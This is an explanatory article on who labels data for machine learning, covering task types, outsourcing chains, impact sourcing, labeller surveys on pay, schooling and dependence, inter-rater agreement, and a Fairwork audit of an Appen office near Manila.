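# Who labels data for machine learning: working conditions, worker diversity and hiring through social enterprises

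## What data labelling is and how labellers are hired

Data labelling means attaching categories, marks, transcripts or judgements to data so that engineers can use it to train or test a machine-learning model, a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a model that finds pedestrians in video, for example, engineers need many frames in which people have already marked the pedestrians. More than 50,000 people labelled by hand the 14 million images in ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 leap in image recognition, according to Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues in *Where does AI come from?* (2025).

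The people who do this work are variously called annotators, raters, data workers, crowdworkers and microtaskers. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, treat these names as largely interchangeable, and "labeller" covers them all. Technology companies seldom employ labellers directly. Silva (2026), in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found from press reports, union statements and company documents that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 other companies for labelling.

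### What labellers do

To label video for a self-driving car's camera system, a labeller steps through a clip frame by frame and draws a rectangle round each pedestrian. The rules behind *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) required a tight box round the visible part of every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle in every frame, which came to 353,775 boxes. When two people overlapped in the *Event-Based Crossing Dataset (EBCD)* (2025), each got a separate box, wide enough to include a leg stretched out in mid-stride. Labellers may also need to know whether a reflection of a pedestrian counts as a pedestrian. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, by Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), uses this as its example of a case that the client, meaning the company or researcher who orders the labels, should settle in writing beforehand.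 Sometimes a model draws the first boxes and people correct them. Volunteers on the traffic-camera dataset *BMD-45* (2026) tightened loose boxes, added vehicles that the software had missed and deleted boxes with nothing in them.

Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri need recordings of people talking, so some labellers record their own voices, and others transcribe the recordings and tag them for tone, mood, gender and age. Recording is strictly data production rather than labelling, but the same people do both. Tubaro and colleagues surveyed labellers in France who had recorded their voices, stripped identifying details from CVs and tagged objects in pictures.

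In a toxicity task, the labeller reads a passage and decides whether it is abusive, and often in what way, so that a model can learn to recognise similar text. In the best-known case, Kenyan employees of Sama, an outsourcing company with social-enterprise origins, classified disturbing material to help train ChatGPT. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case from *Time* magazine's investigation.

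Content moderation looks similar to data labelling but is a separate job. A moderator screens what users post on a social network and decides, in near real time, whether it may stay up. The same company often employs both moderators and labellers. Pidoux and colleagues include two former Facebook moderators at Sama and a man who worked there in overlapping years as a labeller and quality analyst. Moderators' decisions also become training data for automatic filters, which is one reason studies differ on which moderators they include. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) leaves out moderators whose work does not feed an AI system, while the survey by Pidoux and colleagues covers both labellers and moderators.

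The newest of the main task types is comparing chatbot answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which each labeller read a conversation and two possible replies to its last message, each from a different model. The labeller either chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both replies, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. Labellers could search the internet but could not use a chatbot. Engineers train a second model to predict such preferences and use its scores to steer the chatbot towards answers people like.

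### One order, from client to labeller

The chipmaker NVIDIA commissioned those comparisons. Its researchers picked the conversations, generated the replies and wrote the guidelines. They wanted three to five people to judge each item independently, with a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency for other languages. Two intermediaries found and managed the labellers, Scale AI for the general, scientific and programming items and Translated for the multilingual ones. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

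The intermediary may affect the labels. Scale AI's labellers tended to give firmer verdicts than Translated's. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its labellers, explicitly or not, to judge boldly, but they add that Translated's multilingual questions may have been easier, with smaller differences in quality between the replies.

Clients send instructions down this chain. When an outsourcing company's checkers find a case the instructions do not cover, they can report it to the client, who adjusts the wording, according to Muldoon and colleagues. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a set of labelled company statements on modern slavery, the researchers short-listed two labelling companies, wrote the specification with specialists in business and human rights, and revised it whenever the labels showed a pattern of errors. They also reviewed samples every week. Labels are often checked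 more than once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the labelling company's own quality team reviewed each finished batch before the researchers did. The client has the final say. Labellers and managers at the two companies in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) generally assumed that the client knew how the data should look, since only the client knew what the product was for.

The client pays an intermediary, which pays the labeller and usually sets the labeller's rate. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected opinions on chatbot answers, the labelling platform set hourly rates by the labeller's country and education. But the client's price limits what the intermediary can afford to pay, and a big client can push that price down. According to Silva, a single technology company sometimes supplies between 14 and 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue.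 In 2024 Google dropped Appen, which had drawn about 30 per cent of its revenue from Google, a year after American labellers on the project had won a raise. Google said the reason was efficiency, and the timing does not prove otherwise, but Appen cut at least 100 staff afterwards, which shows how much it depended on Google. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that paying per label may encourage speed, while a flat rate with quality targets may encourage care.

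NVIDIA's chain had one intermediary between client and labeller, but others have more. Tubaro and colleagues met a French labeller who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American client used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor, while an Italian contractor managed the daily work. Long chains like this may help explain why the clients interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) had little idea who their labellers were or how they had been trained.

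### Ways of hiring

A crowd platform is a website that hands out small paid tasks to self-employed people. Most follow the model of Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005. Clients post tasks as open calls, labellers do them on their own computers, usually at home, and clients can refuse to pay for work they judge poor. Labellers have no employment contract, so they usually get no minimum wage or sick pay. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most labellers in poorer countries are hired this way, as independent "work providers". A refused task can also lose a labeller future work, because clients screen people by their record. *Quality Assured* (2024) used only Mechanical Turk labellers with a 98 per cent acceptance rate over more than 5,000 tasks, while the usual requirement in research is 95 per cent over 100 tasks.

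An outsourcing company employs or contracts labellers to fill clients' orders, often in an office with supervisors. In Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues found labellers with employment contracts, company computers, daily contact with colleagues and pay in line with other local outsourcing jobs. They also found short contracts, late wages and crowded suburban offices. Clients pay more for this arrangement than for a platform because supervisors can watch the work, sensitive data stay on site and bad batches can be sent back for correction. Outsourcing companies and platforms are becoming more alike. Scale AI manages whole orders, as an outsourcing company would, but it told Silva that it pays the people on its Remotasks platform by the task, as independent contractors.

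Some labellers are hired through community organisations such as charities, training schemes and services for disabled people. These organisations find recruits and sometimes prepare them for the work, but contract, pay and workplace usually depend on a separate employer. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) draws on interviews with ten labellers in China and Australia and describes companies that recruit through local government programmes for disabled people. According to Yang, the companies were losing experienced labellers over poor pay and turned to recruits who were less likely to leave because the job was often their last resort. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a company can recruit from an excluded group without offering it better terms.

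### Social enterprises and impact sourcing

A social enterprise is an organisation that trades for income and has a stated social purpose, which in labelling is giving work to disadvantaged people. It tends to operate like an outsourcing company, with an office, a wage and a supervisor, and sometimes also offers training or a scholarship. Social enterprises can take different legal forms. Digital Divide Data, one of the earliest, was at one time a non-profit in the United States, a non-governmental organisation in Cambodia and a private business in Laos and Kenya.

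That detail comes from the Rockefeller Foundation's *Job Creation Through Building the Field of Impact Sourcing* (2011), a working paper by the consultants Monitor Group. The paper defines the wider practice of impact sourcing as staffing outsourcing centres mainly with workers from the base of the pyramid (people living on less than $3,000 a year in local purchasing power) who have "limited opportunity for sustainable employment", and selling information services from those centres to clients at home and abroad.

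The same paper later gives a looser definition, in which the work may bring formal employment or only supplementary income, and the people need only live in low-income areas with few other jobs. This definition covers university graduates in rural India, whom most providers there were hiring. It also covers txteagle, a company that paid people in phone credit or mobile money for small tasks and did not aim to offer full-time work. Two years later Kennedy, Sheth and colleagues (2013), in *Impact Sourcing*, quoted the Foundation's definition without any income threshold. All of these versions define impact sourcing by whom a company hires, and none sets a wage, a length of contract or a standard of treatment.

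The idea came from both the outsourcing business and poverty policy. By the late 2000s wages and staff turnover were climbing in Indian cities such as Bangalore, and new companies opened centres in small towns and villages, where labour cost less and staff stayed longer. The Rockefeller Foundation estimated that their prices were about 40 per cent below those of urban competitors. On the policy side, the South African government began paying in 2008 to train unemployed school leavers for outsourcing jobs. More than 1,100 went through the pilot, and 77 per cent of them found work in the industry. The Foundation also saw outsourcing as a way to create jobs for poor people in Africa.

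Sources differ on the origin of the word "micro-work", an older name for small online tasks. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) derives it from "micro-finance", small loans to poor people. Muldoon and colleagues trace it to Jeff Bezos, who in 2006 described paying someone a penny to say whether a photo had a human in it. They add that Leila Janah, the founder of Sama (then called Samasource), presented micro-work as a way out of poverty in East Africa.

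Monitor estimated that impact sourcing employed 144,000 people in 2010 and forecast 780,000 by 2015. Most of the work was data entry, transcription and digitising paper records, though some was image tagging. The 21 customers and customers' agents Monitor interviewed mostly wanted low cost and reliable quality, and only a small share of clients put the social cause first. Kennedy and colleagues note that impact sourcing can also happen without a social enterprise, when an ordinary outsourcing company hires disadvantaged people directly or passes part of an order to a smaller firm that does.

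### From several answers to one label

Because any one person can make mistakes, clients often have several labellers judge the same item and combine their answers into an aggregated label. The most common rule is majority vote, so if two labellers call a comment abusive and one calls it harmless, the model is trained to treat it as abusive and the third answer is discarded. *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025) instead had two labellers score each item and a third decide where they differed. NVIDIA kept the three closest grades for each pair of answers, averaged them, and threw out the pair if those three grades differed by more than two points.

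Agreement measures how often labellers give the same answer, and the raw percentage flatters them. Suppose two people each read 100 comments and each marks 10 as abusive. They agree on 90 comments, 85 of them harmless and 5 abusive. Ninety per cent sounds strong, but two people who each picked 10 comments at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

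$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.44 here, despite 90 per cent agreement, because the two people agreed on only 5 of the 15 comments that either of them found abusive. In *PairPref* (2026), two labellers gave the same answer to one question all 400 times, so kappa was undefined and there was no way to tell whether they would have agreed on a case that needed a different answer.

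Kappa also depends on which answers and items are included. Using a version that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, Wang and colleagues report 0.89, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as strong agreement. They attribute the result partly to having already removed outlying answers and the most disputed items.

Whether it makes sense to discard disputed items depends on the task. On an objective task, careful people with clear instructions should reach the same answer, so disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the instructions. Clients can test labellers on such tasks by including items whose answers they already know, as *BMD-45* did with traffic images. On a subjective task, such as judging offensiveness or choosing the better of two chatbot answers, careful people can reasonably differ. Few tasks are wholly objective or subjective, as the pedestrian's reflection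 suggests, but the more subjective ones may have no answer key for testing labellers.

Engineers often call the aggregated label the "ground truth", but Smart and colleagues object that it is a consensus among people, shaped by whoever wrote the instructions, and that disagreement can reveal social and cultural differences. NVIDIA's researchers dropped items that labellers disagreed on widely, taking the disagreement as a sign that the item was too subjective or that someone had missed something. By contrast, the labellers in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, who lived in five countries, were told to follow their own preferences and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Majority voting also discards disagreement, even if nobody chose it for that reason. If four labellers find a joke harmless and the fifth, who belongs to the group it mocks, objects, the model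 is trained only on the label "harmless".

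## Surveys and pay records: who the labellers are and what they earn

Most information about labellers' age, schooling and pay comes from questionnaires that researchers, unions and companies have sent to whichever labellers they could reach. How they recruited respondents affects the results.

### How the surveys reached labellers

The two largest recent surveys recruited respondents through crowd platforms. For *Data Work in Egypt*, DiPLab, a research group that studies work on digital platforms, posted a questionnaire as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. The questionnaire had 133 questions in Arabic and took about half an hour. DiPLab received 639 complete responses and 308 partial ones.

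*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports a survey of American labellers on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. Scale AI paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to run the survey and published the results. In October 2025 Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of the labellers and kept 914 responses after discarding incomplete and contradictory ones. A random selection is better than an open invitation, but the report gives no response rate, and Outlier's labellers may differ from people on platforms with simpler tasks.

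AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American labellers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They distributed the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, through social media and worker networks. On its opening page, they wrote that they hoped to help organisations "working to build worker power", which may have attracted people with a grievance.

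WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports 57 responses to an anonymous survey in Kenya. WageIndicator, which compares pay across countries, ran the survey with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation with 1,100 members. Meta had just ended its contract with Sama, and more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs. The layoffs probably partly explain why nine in ten respondents worried about their future, but they are less likely to have affected how people remembered the previous month's pay.

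Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 labellers in Kenya online, with a co-author from Techworker Community Africa. They found low pay, disparities between men and women, and no compensation for exposure to graphic content. Some respondents worked directly for large technology companies, which is unusual and may affect pay. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that people who work directly with Meta tend to earn well, but that wages are extremely low once the work is outsourced.

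The smallest survey, *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025), reached 30 labellers in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025, partly by having respondents pass the questionnaire on through WhatsApp and Signal. Mushro, who is affiliated with the labelling company Sapien AI, warns that the sample over-represents people with reliable internet and electricity.

| Survey | Responses | Women | Pay |
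|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, two crowd platforms | 639 complete | 24% | Mean $1.22 an hour, $59 a month |
| Kenya, through a labellers' association | 57 | About half | Mean Ksh 21,850 a month for women, Ksh 26,107 for men |
| United States, through a union | 160 | 52% | Median $15 an hour |
| United States, Outlier | 914 | 58% | No rates published |
| Latin America, through personal contacts | 30 | 68.8% | No rates published |

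### Age, sex and schooling

Labellers in Egypt and Kenya are mostly young. Three-quarters of the Egyptian respondents were between 18 and 34, and the Kenyans averaged about 27. The Americans on Outlier were older, with a median age between 35 and 44, close to that of the American workforce.

Labellers were also well educated in every country where they were asked about their schooling. In Egypt 70 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, as did most in Kenya. On Outlier the figure was 84 per cent, twice the share in the American workforce, and more than 40 per cent had a master's or a doctorate. None of these samples resembles the unemployed school leavers whom South Africa trained for outsourcing jobs. Online questionnaires may miss many labellers with little schooling, especially those in offices, but on the platforms most seem to be graduates.

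The share of women is much harder to establish. DiPLab found three men for every woman among labellers in Egypt and suggests that worries about online safety, weak legal protection and cultural constraints keep women away. An International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 labellers in 75 countries, published in 2018, gives some support to the finding that women are a minority, since only one in five respondents in developing countries were women.

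Mushro, by contrast, reports that 68.8 per cent of the Latin American respondents were women. But almost everyone who answered through Mechanical Turk or the survey company Qualtrics was a man, so the women must have come mainly from the informal groups. No whole number of people out of 30 gives 68.8 per cent, but 11 out of 16 does, so perhaps only 16 respondents stated their sex. Mushro's argument that caring duties and economic crisis push women into labelling may be right, but it needs better support than this percentage.

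In the American surveys, four-fifths of the union's respondents were White and 8 per cent Black, while on Outlier about two-thirds were White, 14 per cent Asian and 13 per cent Black. When the union and TechEquity asked about disability, 34 per cent of their respondents reported one. Several interviewees said that illness, disability or caring for relatives kept them out of ordinary workplaces, including a contractor who had given up an on-campus job after catching Covid three times. If that is typical, labelling from home already provides work for many people whom other employers exclude, without any social enterprise being involved. But employers may not adapt the work to them, since only three of the 42 respondents who answered the question about workplace adjustments had one.

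### How much people depend on the money

Three-quarters of the Egyptian respondents needed their platform earnings to pay their bills, and 83 per cent gave financial necessity as their main reason for doing the work. Nearly half had another job, and almost two-thirds of those jobs were full-time, so for many respondents labelling supplements a main wage that does not cover their bills. Many households were poor, with 47 per cent taking in less than 8,000 Egyptian pounds a month (about $169) from all sources.

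Scale AI presents its labellers as professionals earning extra money, and stresses that 94 per cent had other professional or educational activities. That figure includes full-time carers, retired people and people whose only other activity was freelance work. Only 23 per cent had a full-time job elsewhere and 12 per cent a part-time one, while 16 per cent were freelancers looking for a job. When Oxford Economics asked labellers what they used the money for, 87 per cent said rising living costs or regular bills.

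The union and TechEquity found much more hardship among workers in the same country. In their sample, 45 per cent had no other job, a quarter received public assistance (mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes) and 22 per cent had at some time been homeless because they could not afford housing. Some of the difference must come from recruitment, because a union's networks and a company's mailing list do not reach the same people. Some also comes from the questions, as Oxford Economics asked what attracted people to the work, and flexibility scored 91 per cent. The union's respondents valued flexibility too, and many wanted to stay if the pay improved.

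Irregular income makes dependence worse. In Egypt, the largest group of respondents had earnings that varied by more than 100 per cent over three months, on a measure that counts months without data as zero. Half of Mushro's respondents said they were paid for their work only sometimes or infrequently.

### Pay by the hour and by the month

The most detailed pay records are now old. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser plug-in to record 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks. The median labeller earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum wage. The average client paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying clients posted far more work. Logs have a big advantage over questionnaires because they record the unpaid time people spend searching for tasks, on tasks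 they abandon and on work that clients reject. The hourly wage that Hara and colleagues calculated depended heavily on how they counted that time.

The International Labour Organization's survey from the same year put average earnings at $4.43 an hour. Part of the difference is that a few high earners raise an average but not a median. Later figures come mostly from questionnaires, and it is difficult to tell whether pay has improved. DiPLab describes hourly rates as frozen since 2018, but it compares $1.22 in Egypt with $4.43, which it calls a worldwide figure in one place and the average for developing countries in another. Neither can fairly be compared with pay in a single low-wage country.

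Labelling in Egypt pays $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the average Egyptian job, which pays $1.01 according to DiPLab. But labellers' average monthly income of $59 is only 40 per cent of the minimum wage of about $147. Respondents spent 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, or about 53 hours a month, so their low monthly income comes at least as much from short hours as from the hourly rate. The $59 average also overstates typical earnings, since nearly half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month. Some payments arrive late as well. One labeller described Clickworker holding payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, followed by a further wait until the start of the next month.

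In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity found median hourly pay of $14.60 for part-time employees, $21.00 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. Contractors get no overtime pay, so their rate is less generous than it looks. The report's annual figure of $22,620 is based on the overall median of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. It assumes 52 paid weeks, which may be optimistic because respondents had typically been with their employer for only a year.

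Intermediaries also take a share of labellers' pay. GlobalLogic, which supplies labellers to Google, hires some directly and others through staffing agencies. The Nation (2025) reported that the agency workers earned only about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their cut. Pay also varies by location. Mushro writes that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay over three times as much as recordings from Latin America, and an Egyptian in one of DiPLab's focus groups claimed that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas. The Egyptian comparison is one person's impression, but the platform behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* openly set its rates by country.

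### What unpaid time does to an hourly wage

WageIndicator found that the Kenyan women averaged Ksh 21,850 in the month before the survey, and that they also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work. For labellers in general this includes looking for tasks, dealing with possible clients, administration and training. WageIndicator gives no average for the women's paid hours, so suppose they worked 160, or four 40-hour weeks:

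$$\frac{21{,}850}{160} \approx 137 \qquad\qquad \frac{21{,}850}{160 + 20} \approx 121$$

A woman on average pay earns about Ksh 137 per paid hour but about Ksh 121 per hour worked, or 11 per cent less. The percentage lost equals the unpaid share of her working time (20 hours out of 180), so it does not depend on how well the task pays. If she worked 45 paid hours a week, or about 195 a month, for the same monthly pay, she would earn Ksh 112 per paid hour and Ksh 102 per hour worked.

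American labellers lose time in the same way. Two-thirds of the union's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26 per cent spent more than eight, and only 30 per cent were paid for this time. A labeller who works the median hours at the median wage of $15 an hour effectively earns $13.60 an hour after three unpaid hours of waiting a week, or $11.76 after eight.

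The men WageIndicator surveyed in Kenya earned an average of Ksh 26,107 a month, 19 per cent more than the women. These averages were not adjusted for hours, and some men had worked 229 paid hours in the month, or about 53 a week. After adjustment for hours, 94 per cent of women but only 72 per cent of men reached the legal minimum for similar jobs. This suggests that long hours, rather than a better rate, explain much of the men's advantage. Kinyua, however, says that women often earn much less than men for high-quality work. The survey is too small to resolve this, because with 57 respondents a single person shifts the percentage for either sex by three or four points.

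### Why the legal minimum can miss a living wage

A living wage is pay for a standard working week that covers a decent standard of living for a worker and family in a particular place. The legal minimum wage, which a government sets, may be lower. Nearly all the Kenyan women earned at least the minimum, but none earned WageIndicator's Living Tariff, its estimate of what a self-employed labeller needs to charge. Only two men in ten did, and a few of the highest earners reached it by working very long hours.

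One reason is that self-employed labellers working at home pay for their own internet connection, electricity and any insurance, which an employer would otherwise cover. The Living Tariff includes these costs, while the minimum wage is set on the assumption that someone else pays them. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, told WageIndicator that $200 a month does not go very far once a labeller has paid them.

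Minimum wages often do not cover self-employed labellers. No minimum covers labelling in Kenya, so WageIndicator used the minimum for similar jobs. Egypt's 2025 labour law still uses the traditional definition of an employee, so its wage guarantee excludes platform labellers. The American minimum wage likewise excludes contractors. Even where the pay rate is above the minimum, as it seems to be in Egypt, labellers may not get enough hours to live on. A client can therefore truthfully say that its labellers earn more than the minimum wage even if none of them earns a living from the work.

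### Graduates and specialists

The Egyptian figures suggest that many labellers have degrees because graduates are short of other work, rather than because clients now need graduates. Only 12 per cent of DiPLab's respondents held a job that employers usually regard as high-skilled, and one focus-group member wondered whether to leave an engineering degree off their profile to improve their chances of getting tasks. When Oxford Economics asked workers on Outlier which skills mattered most, 94 per cent chose attention to detail and only 39 per cent chose expertise in a subject.

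The evidence of changing demand is better for academic research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks that went to crowd platforms fell from 46.7 to 25.0 per cent, while the share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2 to 53.1 per cent. The share done by people with specialist knowledge rose from 19.2 to 37.2 per cent.

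Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract this information from the papers, after checking it on 41 papers that people had read and classified. On average, the model matched the final human answers about as well as two people matched each other. But these two categories were among the harder ones to judge. On a scale interpreted much like kappa, agreement between two human readers was 0.52 on where labellers came from and only 0.35 on their expertise. The exact size of the change is therefore doubtful, but its direction is more reliable, since random misclassification would weaken a trend and is unlikely to create one this large.

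Commercial demand also seems to be moving towards specialists, though the evidence is thinner. NVIDIA's project required a relevant degree for science questions. Mushro dates the change to the release in early 2025 of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which suggested that a small set of excellent data could replace a much larger one. Companies then looked for doctors, programmers and people with doctorates, and basic tasks became scarce. On Outlier's Spanish-language forum, labellers kept asking whether any projects were still running. Mushro argues that women lose most, because platforms give the better-paid work, such as three-dimensional mapping and step-by-step reasoning, to people with credentials or company connections. Mushro writes as an insider and draws on forum posts, but did not measure how men's and women's tasks changed.

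Most of the newer work is also outside science. On Outlier, 21 per cent of labellers worked mostly on language, 18 per cent on creative writing and 13 per cent on general projects, compared with 6 per cent on biology, 5 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on coding. For a large part of this workforce, a degree may be mainly a filter, showing that someone can write clearly and follow long instructions. If so, the filter makes labelling harder to enter for the people impact sourcing is meant to hire.

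### Why nobody can count the workforce

Estimates of the number of labellers differ too much to be measures of the same thing. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that the makers of the largest AI models rely on tens of thousands of labellers worldwide, but say there is too little public data to be exact. Scale AI estimates that about 200,000 people had "earning opportunities" in labelling in 2024 in the United States alone. Oxford Economics derived that number from Scale AI's records and an estimate of the industry's American revenue, which it could only narrow to between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion. Someone who labels for two hours a week counts as much towards the 200,000 as someone who does it full-time.

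Labellers are hard to count because many have several accounts. The union's 160 respondents named 28 employers between them. In Egypt, DiPLab identified 11 major platforms. The most used, a Microsoft system called UHRS, takes on labellers through other companies, including Clickworker, Appen and OneForma. One person could be registered with all three. Company registers don't show where labellers work either. Of the 30 intermediaries Silva identified for SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, 20 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour takes place in poorer countries.

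A random sample requires a list of labellers, and only the platforms and outsourcing companies have such lists. Oxford Economics could select people at random because Scale AI was paying for the survey. Other researchers have to rely on volunteers, who may be angrier, more sociable or more often online than other labellers. People who quit the work are largely missing from the surveys, and there may be many of them, since only 21 per cent of the union's respondents had been with their employer for more than three years.

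Secrecy clauses make labellers less likely to volunteer for surveys. Many sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their work, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of their respondents anonymous to protect them from retaliation. Mushro adds that some people accept terms they may not understand. Labellers may also be unable to tell researchers whose model they worked on.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers who publish work using labelled data usually report where they recruited labellers (90 per cent of tasks) and how many items those people labelled (86 per cent). They mention training for only 19 per cent of tasks and language ability for 24 per cent. Between the first and second halves of the period, the share of tasks for which researchers did not say whether they had paid the labellers fell from 62.5 to 36.7 per cent, and the share with a stated rate of pay rose from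 18.1 to 31.8 per cent.

Authors still rarely report labellers' personal details. From 2022 to 2025 they gave ages for 7.3 per cent of tasks, sex for 8.3 per cent and country of origin for 2.9 per cent. These figures are more reliable than those on expertise, since human readers agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper gave ages. Reporting of education appears to have risen much more, from 22 to 47 per cent, but partly because the researchers told the model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its labellers as experts.

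A checklist that the field's main association introduced in 2022, which asks authors about their data and labelling, made no clear difference to reporting, which had been improving before it and improved more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator" and "crowdsourcing", so their sample probably favours authors who care most about labelling, and the true reporting rates may be lower. They point out that a detail missing from a paper does not prove that the researchers failed to record it. But readers of a paper on hate speech usually cannot find out from it whether any of the labellers belonged to the groups under attack.

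## Fieldwork and audits: conditions at platforms and outsourcing companies

Questionnaires show that many labellers have irregular incomes, but rarely show why. Researchers can better trace the cause by interviewing labellers and managers, visiting offices, or comparing company policies with what staff describe.

For *Whose AI Dream?*, three researchers at Google interviewed 25 labellers in India between December 2020 and July 2021, along with ten industry specialists and twelve engineers who used labelled data. Covid ruled out office visits, so they talked by video call. A recruitment agency found the labellers, most of whom marked up images for self-driving cars at commercial companies. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. *Invisible Workers,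 Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, covers Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. It draws on 38 interviews with experts, three online meetings and published work. Most of the experts who agreed to be named are academics, campaigners or organisers.

Interviews are a good way to learn how a practice works. When a labeller describes how a supervisor sets the daily target, other people can check each step and see who gains from it. But 25 interviews cannot show what share of companies set targets that way, especially when an agency or a union recruited the interviewees. Agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because GIZ takes many of its details from Equidem.

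### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies out of ten. It has five principles worth two points each, and a company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first. Researchers collect published documents, question managers and hear from workers. Outside reviewers then score the company independently, and it can respond to the provisional result with more evidence. Fairwork awards a point only where it has enough evidence, so a missing point may mean that the company doesn't meet the standard or that Fairwork couldn't confirm that it does.

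| Principle | First point | Second point | Appen, Imus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Local minimum wage for all hours worked | Living wage | 1 |
| Conditions | Safe work, limited hours, proper breaks | Paid leave and help with health costs | 0 |
| Contracts | Clear contract that can last as long as the project | Permanent contract on offer after three years | 0 |
| Management | No harassment or discrimination, and a right of appeal | Limits on surveillance, with explanations of automated decisions | 2 |
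| Representation | A safe, documented way to raise concerns together | Union recognition, bargaining or a share in running the company | 1 |

The last column gives the result for an office in Imus, a city near Manila, where Appen employed about 1,400 people on labelling and similar work in September 2024. Fairwork (2025) visited that November, interviewed 14 workers for about an hour each and received 129 usable survey replies, from roughly 9 per cent of the workforce. Appen had agreed to the audit and emailed the invitation to all its staff, but workers signed up on a separate page and gave private contact details. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to reply, but a company that agrees to an audit is probably not the worst in its industry.

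### What the auditors found in Imus

Workers in Imus earn ₱16,222.73 a month before tax, about $278. Appen received its point for pay because their basic rate of roughly ₱644 a day is 15 per cent above the regional minimum of ₱560. With allowances, they earn ₱743 a day, below the living wage of ₱1,146 that Fairwork took from the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research organisation.

Appen's managers objected that this figure was meant for a family rather than for each worker. IBON publishes it as a "family living wage", but it advised Fairwork to apply it to individual earners because nobody can estimate how many earners each family has. Two Appen workers living together would earn ₱1,486 a day, which is above the threshold, while a single parent would earn 65 per cent of it. In the survey, 57 per cent of workers said they worried about living costs most of the time or always, and 5 per cent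 said they never did.

The points Fairwork gave Appen for management are harder to reconcile with the interviews. Several workers described their managers as supportive, and Appen has written rules against harassment and retaliation. But a long-serving labeller whom Fairwork calls Carlos described favouritism and reported seeing people lose their jobs after complaining. Fairwork's own standard is that workers should not suffer for raising concerns. Its reviewers evidently made a judgement to give more weight to the policies and the other interviews.

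Appen made 15 changes during the audit. It stopped using Time Doctor, a program that can record workers' screens, and removed a clause from its privacy notice that allowed it to collect data on union membership. It gave workers a written right to appeal against dismissal within five working days. Content moderators got ten extra days of paid leave a year and access to counselling. Appen also set up a forum that meets monthly in paid time, and workers elect its leaders. Fairwork gave Appen the point for representation because of this forum. Without the audit, Appen would have scored three at most.

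None of the 15 changes raised pay or lengthened contracts. Appen's managers described permanent contracts and paid leave for first-year workers as near-term goals. Both would cost the company money even when clients sent no work, which may be why it made cheaper changes first.

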